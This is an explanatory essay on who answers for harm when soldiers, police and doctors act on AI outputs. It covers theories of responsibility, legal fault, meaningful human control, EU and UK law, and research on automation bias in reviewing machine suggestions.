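# Human accountability for AI decisions in war, policing and medicine, and what counts as reasonable effort

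## What does it mean for a person to be responsible for a decision made with AI?

Human accountability for AI decisions is the question of who must answer for harm that results when a person acts on an AI system's output. Soldiers, police officers and doctors now work with software that proposes a target, a suspect or a diagnosis, and their institutions usually require a person, the reviewer, to accept or reject the proposal. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, attributes many of the legal difficulties partly to this fact in *AI and the Law* (2025).

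Three invented cases will recur. In the first, an army officer reviews a list of proposed targets generated by software that combines drone footage, phone intercepts and records of people's movements. The software has flagged a two-storey house as an enemy command post. She has four minutes to review it, and she approves the strike. The commanders had left the week before, and the bombs kill a family.

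A detective has a blurred still from a shop robbery. A face-recognition search of police photographs returns one man as the most likely match, and the detective arrests him. The man spends two nights in a cell. His employer's time sheets would have shown that he was forty miles away during the robbery.

A radiologist reads chest scans after software has sorted them. The software marks one scan as clear, and she glances at it and signs the report. Eleven months later another doctor finds a tumour, and its outline is faintly visible on the old scan.

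### How the person's part shrinks

People usually describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle that runs from information to action. The expression is older than modern AI. In *The End of the Loop*, the United States Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that divides control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Current usage distinguishes more steps, and the officer's role shrinks with each one.

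A decision-support system lists the house among places worth a look, but nothing happens unless she acts. She can read the intercepts, ask for another drone flight, compare the house with other candidates, and choose the weapon and the time.

When a human is in the loop, no strike happens until she approves it. That can also be true of decision support, but if the software has already matched a house with an aircraft and a time, all she has left to do is approve or reject the strike.

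With a human on the loop, a strike goes ahead automatically unless the operator stops it within, say, forty seconds. If a phone call distracts her for that long, the strike goes ahead just as it would if she had considered it and decided to allow it.

Under full autonomy, with the human out of the loop, the officer drew a boundary on a map that morning, set the kinds of object the weapon may attack, and switched it on. The weapon then finds the house on its own. She chose only an area and a category of object, and she may learn of the house only afterwards. Under United States policy, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. The directive does not cover software that is not itself a weapon. As DiNapoli points out, this excludes tools that only nominate targets,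 such as the one in the officer's case, although such a tool may do more than any missile to determine who dies.

Medicine uses the same terms, but Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, base the form of human oversight on the risk. They put a researcher in the loop to confirm the software's choice of patients for a clinical trial, and on the loop where software processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on the ones it cannot handle. Armed forces often have to base oversight on how much time there is to act. The US Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described it as near the limit of what people can react to. Some critics say that a person in that position is out of the loop.

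Even without time pressure, the labels are ambiguous because they depend on which task counts as the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only watches from outside if the task is keeping the distance. He concludes that the Pentagon should stop using the terms. That seems too strong, since they are still useful for showing whether the harm could have happened without anyone's approval. They do not show whether the person who approved was a real decision-maker, whose own assessment settled the matter, or a nominal approver, who lacked the time, information, skill or authority to decide otherwise.

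People are given a role in AI-assisted decisions for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down, preserving a job and carrying the liability. A radiologist needs time with each scan if the hospital employs her to catch missed tumours, but little more than access to the system if it mainly wants a licensed doctor's name on the report.

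### Four senses of "responsible"

When the patient's family ask whether the radiologist was responsible, they may be asking whether she caused the delay, owes them an explanation, deserves blame, or must pay or face punishment. Arguments about AI often go wrong because people switch from one of these questions to another.

Causation is the weakest sense of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may not be to blame. The radiologist is one cause of the delay because her signature closed the file. The software, the people who trained it and whoever set the number of scans she reads in a day are also causes.

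Responsibility also involves answerability, or having to explain what you did. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff imagines that you find your parked car badly damaged and I tell you that I drove into it. You may demand an explanation, but you should not blame me yet. Perhaps I swerved to avoid a child, which justifies what I did, or perhaps the steering failed in a car I had maintained conscientiously, which excuses it. In either case, I admit that I caused the damage but escape blame. If I had swerved to avoid a snail, or had never had the car checked, my explanation would fail. The unchecked car matters most for AI, because a reviewer who could not have caught an error when signing may still be at fault for something earlier, such as never having learned what kinds of tumour the software tends to miss.

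On the standard analysis that Duff sets out, blame depends on control and knowledge. A man who breaks a vase because a running child knocked him into it lacked control. If he instead breaks it by opening a door that its owner had just put it behind, he lacked knowledge, and nobody could have expected him to know it was there. Whether the officer is to blame therefore depends on whether she could really have refused the target, and whether she knew or should have known that the commanders had gone. If nobody meets both conditions, some philosophers say there is a responsibility gap.

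Liability is the legal consequence, either compensation or punishment. Duff uses the word for moral blame as well as conviction, but moral blame and legal liability need separate names when institutions are involved, because the party that pays is often not the party at fault.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four kinds of responsibility, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Role responsibility is a duty that exists before anything has gone wrong, such as a sea captain's responsibility for his ship. It determines what the officer, the detective and the radiologist ought to have been doing, and so what counts as a lapse, but not who caused a particular harm.

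A person can bear one kind of responsibility without the others. Suppose the radiologist had studied the scan properly, but the tumour was hidden behind a rib. She would still have helped cause the missed diagnosis and would still owe the family an explanation, but she would deserve no blame and owe no money. Now suppose the officer had approved the house as a target without opening the file, and it turned out to be a working command post with no civilians nearby. The officer would deserve blame for risking civilian lives but would owe nobody compensation. A police chief may have to explain the false arrest to the public without ever having heard of the man. A hospital may have to pay for a radiologist's carelessness even if its managers did everything well.

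### The ladder of fault

Law grades fault, and the detective's case can stand on any rung.

Strict liability is the lowest standard and does not require fault. English law has made it an offence to cause polluting matter to enter controlled waters, even if the person did not know, and could not have known, that this was happening. A hypothetical equivalent in policing would make the force pay for every wrongful arrest based on a face match, however careful the detective had been.

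Negligence means taking less care than a sensible person in the same role would have taken. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me*, gives the example of a doctor who fails to check for allergies and prescribes a drug her patient is allergic to. The detective is negligent if a competent colleague would have phoned the employer.

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The detective is reckless if he realised the still was too blurred to rely on but made the arrest anyway. Intent is the most serious level of fault, and it would mean that he wanted this man in a cell and used the match as a pretext.

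The level of fault matters because each level has different consequences. Negligence can make a person liable in civil law, which usually means paying compensation. To be a crime, negligence often has to be "gross" (very serious), and for many offences even gross negligence is not enough. In Duff's example, a person who breaks a vase through simple carelessness deserves moral blame but is not guilty of criminal damage in English law, which requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

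The higher levels of fault, such as knowledge and recklessness, are especially hard to apply when AI is involved because they depend on what was in somebody's mind. The Law Commission considers a company whose AI system sends investors statements that no employee checks, some of which are false. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the employees did not know about the false statements, so a crime that requires knowledge is hard to prove, and recklessness depends on whether the company was aware of the risk. A reviewer who checks less may therefore be safer from conviction, because she knows less. Negligence can still apply to her, since failing to check can itself be the fault.

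English law also has offences that fall between strict liability and ordinary criminal fault. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, prosecutors need only prove that a shopkeeper sold food that breached safety requirements. The shopkeeper can then escape conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Duff calls this strict answerability, meaning that she must explain herself even if she did nothing wrong, but can be convicted only if she was at fault. Critics object that it forces innocent people to prove their innocence. Duff answers that defendants who plead self-defence already have a similar burden, and that in everyday morality people expect an explanation from anyone who breaks a vase, careless or not.

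The comparison with self-defence is weaker than it looks. An accused person who claims self-defence need only produce some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim, while the Act's wording requires the shopkeeper to prove her diligence. For AI, that requirement suits a hospital or a police force, which chose the software and keeps the records, much better than a single reviewer who may not have access to the logs she needs to clear herself.

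### Who can be held to account

The reviewer is the easiest person to identify, but others may also be responsible. Her superior set the pace and the rules, and in war a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. The developer built the system, and her institution bought it and decided how many cases she would handle. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

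"The developer" may be several firms. The Law Commission notes that a few organisations build the largest models, which other companies train further and put into their own products. It also raises the radical option of giving AI systems legal personality, though it accepts that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

Accountability can fall unevenly across such a list, as it did after the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew steered the ship through touch screens, a system that was automated but not AI in the modern sense. They lost track of which station controlled the steering, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy's first investigation blamed the crew, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty.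 The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to press reports, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against scapegoating, because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. The crew could still be at fault. The Navy found that they didn't know their equipment well enough, which can be true even if the system was badly designed. A finding against the designer need not reduce the captain's blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

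Civil law can hold organisations liable as well as individuals. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work. Under a non-delegable duty, an organisation stays liable even after handing the task to someone else. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, covers both in a statement on English law issued in July 2026, according to *Liability for AI Harms Legal Statement published* by the barristers' chambers 5RB. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the statement's conclusion that makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee. It also reports that professionals can be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. The radiologist could therefore be at fault for trusting the software or for leaving it switched off.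 The law firm Stevens & Bolton cautions that the statement does not bind courts and covers only unintended harm.

### Why compare war, policing and medicine

War, policing and medicine all had duties of care long before they used software. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, police need proper grounds to arrest anyone, and doctors owe their patients reasonable care. We can therefore ask what these existing duties require when a machine has made a suggestion, without inventing an ethics of AI from scratch.

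People carry out those duties under very different time pressures. The officer may have minutes, and an operator defending against incoming rockets has seconds. The detective can usually take a day to check an alibi. The radiologist's time pressure comes from the queue of scans, which the hospital controls, rather than from any single scan.

Secrecy also varies by field. A patient can normally obtain the scan and the report, but a suspect may never learn that a face match started the case unless the prosecution discloses it. DiNapoli observes that in national security, algorithms that are hard to understand operate inside institutions that are secretive by nature. An outsider may therefore be unable to learn how the software reached its result, or even that anyone used it.

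Access to a court follows much the same order. In England and Wales, an injured patient can already rely on negligence and product liability. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (SCL, 2026) reports the Taskforce's view that victims have remedies even without a special AI statute. The arrested man will normally come before a judge and may be able to sue afterwards, though some countries give police officers broad immunities. Relatives of the family in the house will seldom find a court willing to hear a claim against a foreign army. If anyone examines whether the officer took enough care, it will probably be her own side.

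## How can one tell a real decision-maker from a nominal approver?

The file will contain a record that the officer approved the strike, and when. That record would be the same whether she spent the four minutes comparing phone records or approved the strike on the house while answering another call. An investigator has to find out what she was able to do with the proposal and what she did with it.

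A person can have the means to make a real decision and still not make one. The detective had a phone, a free afternoon and the authority to wait, so he was not a nominal approver. But he used none of them, and he relied on the match instead of his own assessment to make the arrest. He could have been the real decision-maker but wasn't, so he is more accountable than a colleague whose sergeant had ordered the arrest.

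### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from a single mind to systems of people, software and procedures.

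Their first condition, tracking, requires the arrangement's behaviour to vary with the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. One can test this by supposing the facts had been different. If there had been children in the house, would something in the chain have detected them, and would the strike then have stopped? Being right most of the time is not enough. In a well-known example, an image classifier reliably separated wolves from huskies, but only by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

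The officer's software could have the same defect. If it identified command posts from phone traffic, and a cousin kept using one of the commanders' phones after they left, the house would stay on the list. The arrangement as a whole might still pass if the rules required a new drone flight before each strike, because the flight could have shown a family hanging out washing. But the officer had four minutes and no flight, so nothing in the arrangement responded to the commanders' departure.

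The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers who built the radiologist's software know that it misses tumours near the collarbone, but assume that a doctor reads every scan in full. The radiologist accepts that she answers for each report, but trusts the software when it marks a scan clear. Together they know enough to prevent a missed tumour, but the condition fails because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

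Wood (2026), a philosopher, objects that tracking is too demanding. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F and forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood says he still controls it and is at fault for forgetting. He argues that a commander can likewise control a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, by limiting in advance where it operates and what it targets. He also accepts that an operator who must press a button to release a weapon lacks meaningful control unless she understands the machine and the situation.

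The thermostat example works because everyone knows what a thermostat doesn't measure. The officer may not know which facts her software leaves out, in which case she cannot compensate for them. So Wood's argument succeeds only for people who understood their tool's limits when they started using it, which makes it much closer to tracing than to a rejection of both conditions.

Neither condition is specific to the reviewer, however, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons and understanding to belong to designers, programmers or lawmakers. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if the officer who reviews its output is a nominal approver.

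### What the reviewer herself needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that the reviewer must meet for her oversight to reduce risk.

A real decision-maker needs causal power, the ability to change the outcome. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores what she does. An officer who refuses to approve a strike on a house has only a pseudo-option if headquarters then sends the request to other officers until one approves it. An unattractive option still counts. Refusing may anger the officer's colonel, but she has causal power if her refusal stops the strike.

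A real decision-maker needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help. This doesn't require perfect knowledge. A radiologist with the whole scan on her screen has access if she also has the time and skill to read it. An officer who sees only an address, a label and a confidence score has very little access.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can a job so dull that any ordinary person's mind would wander, which is a real danger for someone reading hundreds of normal scans. Acting quickly does not by itself remove self-control. Sterz and colleagues hold that a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures someone, has made a real decision.

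The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the reviewer must want to reduce the risk. A second role can conflict with that aim. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must watch for unfairness in hiring software and also invite only the best candidates to interview. The detective would have a similar conflict if his superiors judged him by how quickly he made arrests.

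On their account, the first three conditions add up to moral responsibility, and effectiveness also requires the fourth. A radiologist who has ample time, skill and authority but doesn't bother to look is therefore fully responsible but ineffective. A conscientious officer whose refusals change nothing is also ineffective, but she is not responsible for failing to stop the strike. Discipline might help in the radiologist's case but would not in the officer's. People also seem to sense when they lack a real choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash.

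Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. For weapons, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had already suggested an answer. Their working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
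2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. The military has designed and tested the weapon, and trained the operators, so that they can control it effectively.

They illustrate the first component with a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. The person fires a weapon with each press but has no information about what it will hit or why.

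Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, under which a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". They point out that nobody has had that since at least the invention of the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range gets all of his information from sensors and computers. They regard him as in control because he judges whether to fire, using that information and what he knows about the weapon and the wider situation.

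The officer also depends on machines for what she knows. The pilot's instruments show him that there is an aircraft and where it is heading, but her software labels the house a command post, and whether it is one is much of what she is supposed to judge. She is in a position like the pilot's if she can open the intercepts and footage behind that label, and close to the person with the light bulb if she can't.

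Horowitz and Scharre also allow people to rely on each other's judgment. A pilot may bomb a fixed target that staff officers and lawyers chose, and those people then answer for their choice. This is harder to extend to a target selected by software, which cannot be held responsible. Either an officer checks the selection, or responsibility has to rest with the people who tested the software and decided to rely on it.

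### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify people by their causal position, calling a human in the loop a gate and a human on the loop a switch. They argue that these roles differ in kind, although a widely used scale of automation puts them at neighbouring levels, as if the second were only slightly more automated.

An officer whose approval is required for each decision provides no oversight if she clicks "approve" every time. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor who can interrupt the process may protect people better, even if most decisions go ahead without her. But that depends on the supervisor being alert.

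Many reviewers both take part in a process and supervise it. The radiologist completes the report by signing it, and the hospital also expects her to notice when the software goes wrong. Baum and Laux worry that someone who works inside a process loses the distance she needs to supervise it. They suggest asking whether she could have reached the same judgment independently. A judge who sees a risk score can still weigh the case without it. A clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system may have learned to judge danger by the system's categories, and may do so even when overriding an alert. The radiologist may similarly have learned to look hardest where the software marks the image.

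One remedy is to share oversight with other people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects a report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in the software's performance over many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. If the software misses a tumour type once in a thousand scans, the designer may easily spot a pattern that the radiologist cannot see. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Adding layers can spread that illusion if the people in each layer assume that someone in another is checking.

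### What counts as human involvement in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the rule by employing someone to click "approve".

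European data protection regulators distinguished real review from nominal approval in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to the IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has supplied.

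The radiologist has the authority and competence, but a glance is not a thorough assessment. If the patient had written on a form that he was coughing blood, she should have read the form. The GDPR does not cover the detective, because a separate EU directive with a similar rule governs police data. The GDPR also does not cover the officer's strike.

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered who makes the decision when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. The Court held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. It rejected the view that the agency merely prepared a decision that the bank then made, because this would have left a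 gap in the law, with the agency outside Article 22 and the bank able to point to its own staff. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The same reasoning would apply to a police force whose detectives arrested nearly everyone a face search returned. The unit that ran the search would in effect be choosing whom to arrest. The judgment itself does not cover this case, because it interprets the GDPR. The Court also did not say exactly how strong the reliance must be. But the judgment does mean that the person who acts last in a process is not necessarily the one who makes the decision.

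Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Parallel provisions apply the test to the police. The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, described it in earlier guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers should have real influence on the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also weigh the recommendation with other factors instead of applying it routinely.

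The EU's AI Act deals more with preparing people to oversee a system than with what they do in a given case. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article also requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital or police force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

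Baum and Laux think Article 14 of the AI Act may give stronger protection than Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording might be satisfied by a human who merely takes part. They are right about the wording, although the regulators' guidance narrows the difference. But the AI Act may not prevent a hospital from appointing an excellent radiologist, training her well, and then giving her so many scans that she can only glance at them. Whether the hospital had broken Article 26 would depend on whether the "support" it requires includes enough time.

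These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as police face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover the officer's software.

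### Signs that can be measured

None of these tests comes with a number, but an institution can collect evidence on most of them from its own records.

The time a reviewer spends on a case limits how much checking they can have done. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The officer has four minutes, but in that time she has to establish who is in the house now, who lives next door, and whether another weapon would do less damage. A military could write down those steps and time a competent officer carrying them out. It could also check whether an officer's review time varies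 between cases, since a radiologist who takes six seconds over every scan, easy or difficult, is probably not reading them.

A real decision-maker also examines evidence that the machine did not select for her. If the software shows an officer three clips of armed men entering a house and omits nine of children leaving it, it has largely determined her answer. An auditor can count how often reviewers open the full footage, an older scan, or a source outside the system, such as an employer's time sheets. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who sees a risk score first tends to notice the facts that agree with it. One solution is to have her record her own view before she sees the score. People tend to like systems less when they have to think first, but the record then shows what the reviewer thought without help and how often she changed her mind.

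Refusal rates are the easiest sign to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose four reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations received | Wrong ones refused | Correct ones refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| C | 100 | 1 | 9 | 1% |
| D | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

How often a reviewer refuses an AI's recommendations does not show whether the reviewer is really making the decisions. Suppose four reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations. A's include 10 errors, and A refuses only those 10. B's include 100 errors, and B refuses only 10 of them. C refuses 10 at random without reading any. All three refuse 1%. D receives 100 errors, as B does, and refuses 100 recommendations at random. D's 10% refusal rate makes D look the most independent, but on average D catches only 10 errors, no more than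 B, and blocks 90 correct recommendations.

In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer refuses, and *w* the share of correct ones that she refuses, then

refusal rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

A low refusal rate may mean that the software is good, that the reviewer is careless, or that someone earlier in the chain has already removed the doubtful cases, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply. It becomes informative once an independent check has shown how often the software is wrong. If 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer refuses only 1% of them all, she is catching at most one error in ten.

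The same caution applies to the Court's observation about SCHUFA's scores. A bank that studied every file for itself might also agree with an accurate score almost every time. Only cases where the score and the file support different decisions can show which one the bank follows.

The quality of refusals matters more than their number, because a reviewer who often overrides correct outputs can make the results worse. Gaube and colleagues set the demanding goal that the person and the AI together should do better than either alone. To check the quality of refusals, an institution can give an independent expert a sample of refused and approved cases without revealing which are which. In medicine, later scans will often show who was right, but people may never find out whether a strike was rightly refused.

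Planted errors avoid much of this difficulty, because the institution knows the right answer in advance. It slips cases with known mistakes into the reviewer's ordinary work, counts how many she catches, and withdraws them before anybody acts on them. Real errors may be too rare to measure her by. If the software misses one tumour in every thousand scans and the radiologist reads fifty scans a day, she meets such a case about once a month. Planting twenty gives a result much sooner, though a rough one. If she catches fourteen, her true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. The planted cases also need to resemble the software's real mistakes, since an obvious tumour would test very little. It is safer to test the officer in an exercise, because people could be killed if somebody forgot to withdraw a planted target.

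Finally, an auditor can examine what happens to people who refuse. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain a decision may make reviewers more attentive, but if only overrides require a report, reviewers may avoid overriding an output for fear that they couldn't justify it. The auditor can compare the paperwork for approving and refusing, check whether frequent refusers get worse evaluations or lose their posts, and count how often superiors reverse refusals. The officer could catch nineteen of twenty planted errors and still be a nominal approver if the houses she refuses go back on the list for the next shift.

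## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Researchers measure how well reviewers catch errors by giving them cases with known answers, including some the machine got wrong. In two breast-screening experiments, radiologists correctly judged between a fifth and a half of the cases the machine got wrong. Reviewers also overrule the machine when it is right, so a review can add more errors than it removes.

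### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission), as the detective did when he arrested the man the search returned. It also leads them to miss things because the machine did not flag them (an error of omission), as the radiologist did when she glanced at a scan marked clear.

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a simulated flight experiment in which some volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those volunteers missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which explained such errors by how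 people divide their attention. People with several tasks look less often at the one the machine seems to be handling.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice. It gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the scores. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

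| Radiologists | Correct score when the suggestion was right | Correct score when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong score more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the readings had no consequences for patients and that real software is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The effect in a hospital could be smaller, because the radiologist is responsible for a real patient, or larger, because months of correct suggestions give her more reason to trust the next one.

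A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied omission, the error in the radiologist's case. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers read the same 60 cases twice, first without help and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers the tool had failed to mark when reading without it, but only 39% when using it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often and more briefly on those scans when they used the tool.

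False alarms did not do the same harm. On 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Chen's team concluded that makers should worry more about what their tools miss than about false alarms, although extra marks also slow readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

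Readers do not always resist false alarms so well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Both studies are small, and Chen's deliberately used a set of cases full of errors, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

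### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons along with its suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

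Doctors with the faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Three of their six suggestions were sound, so the loss on the faulty cases alone was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the model was optional and that about 70% of doctors in both groups used it. The researchers planted the mistakes themselves, so the result depends less on the model's quality than on how doctors react to a plausible error. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

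In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and switched from 23 right ones to wrong ones.

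Doctors who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. The model, Llama-4 Scout, was also far from the strongest available in 2026. Still, the finding weakens the case for relying on citations to let reviewers check a machine's work, because a citation can also make a wrong answer convincing.

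A similar arrangement can do net harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images was above 25%, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected 29 errors but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones, a net loss of nine. These experts may have been no more gullible than the doctors in Chanda's study, because a less accurate adviser gives people fewer chances to correct their mistakes and more chances to abandon correct judgements.

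Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary trust in advice. But a fault in widely used software can mislead more people than a mistaken colleague can, because it can affect reviewers in every hospital that has bought the software.

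### Faces and military judgements

People are surprisingly poor at matching the faces of strangers, even though they compare faces all the time, so the detective's task is harder than it looks. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10–30% of such judgements wrong, depending on the test, although a few people are nearly perfect.

Choosing from a list of lookalikes is harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The algorithm could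 reliably find a matching person among more than a million, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, so the staff were the weaker part of the system.

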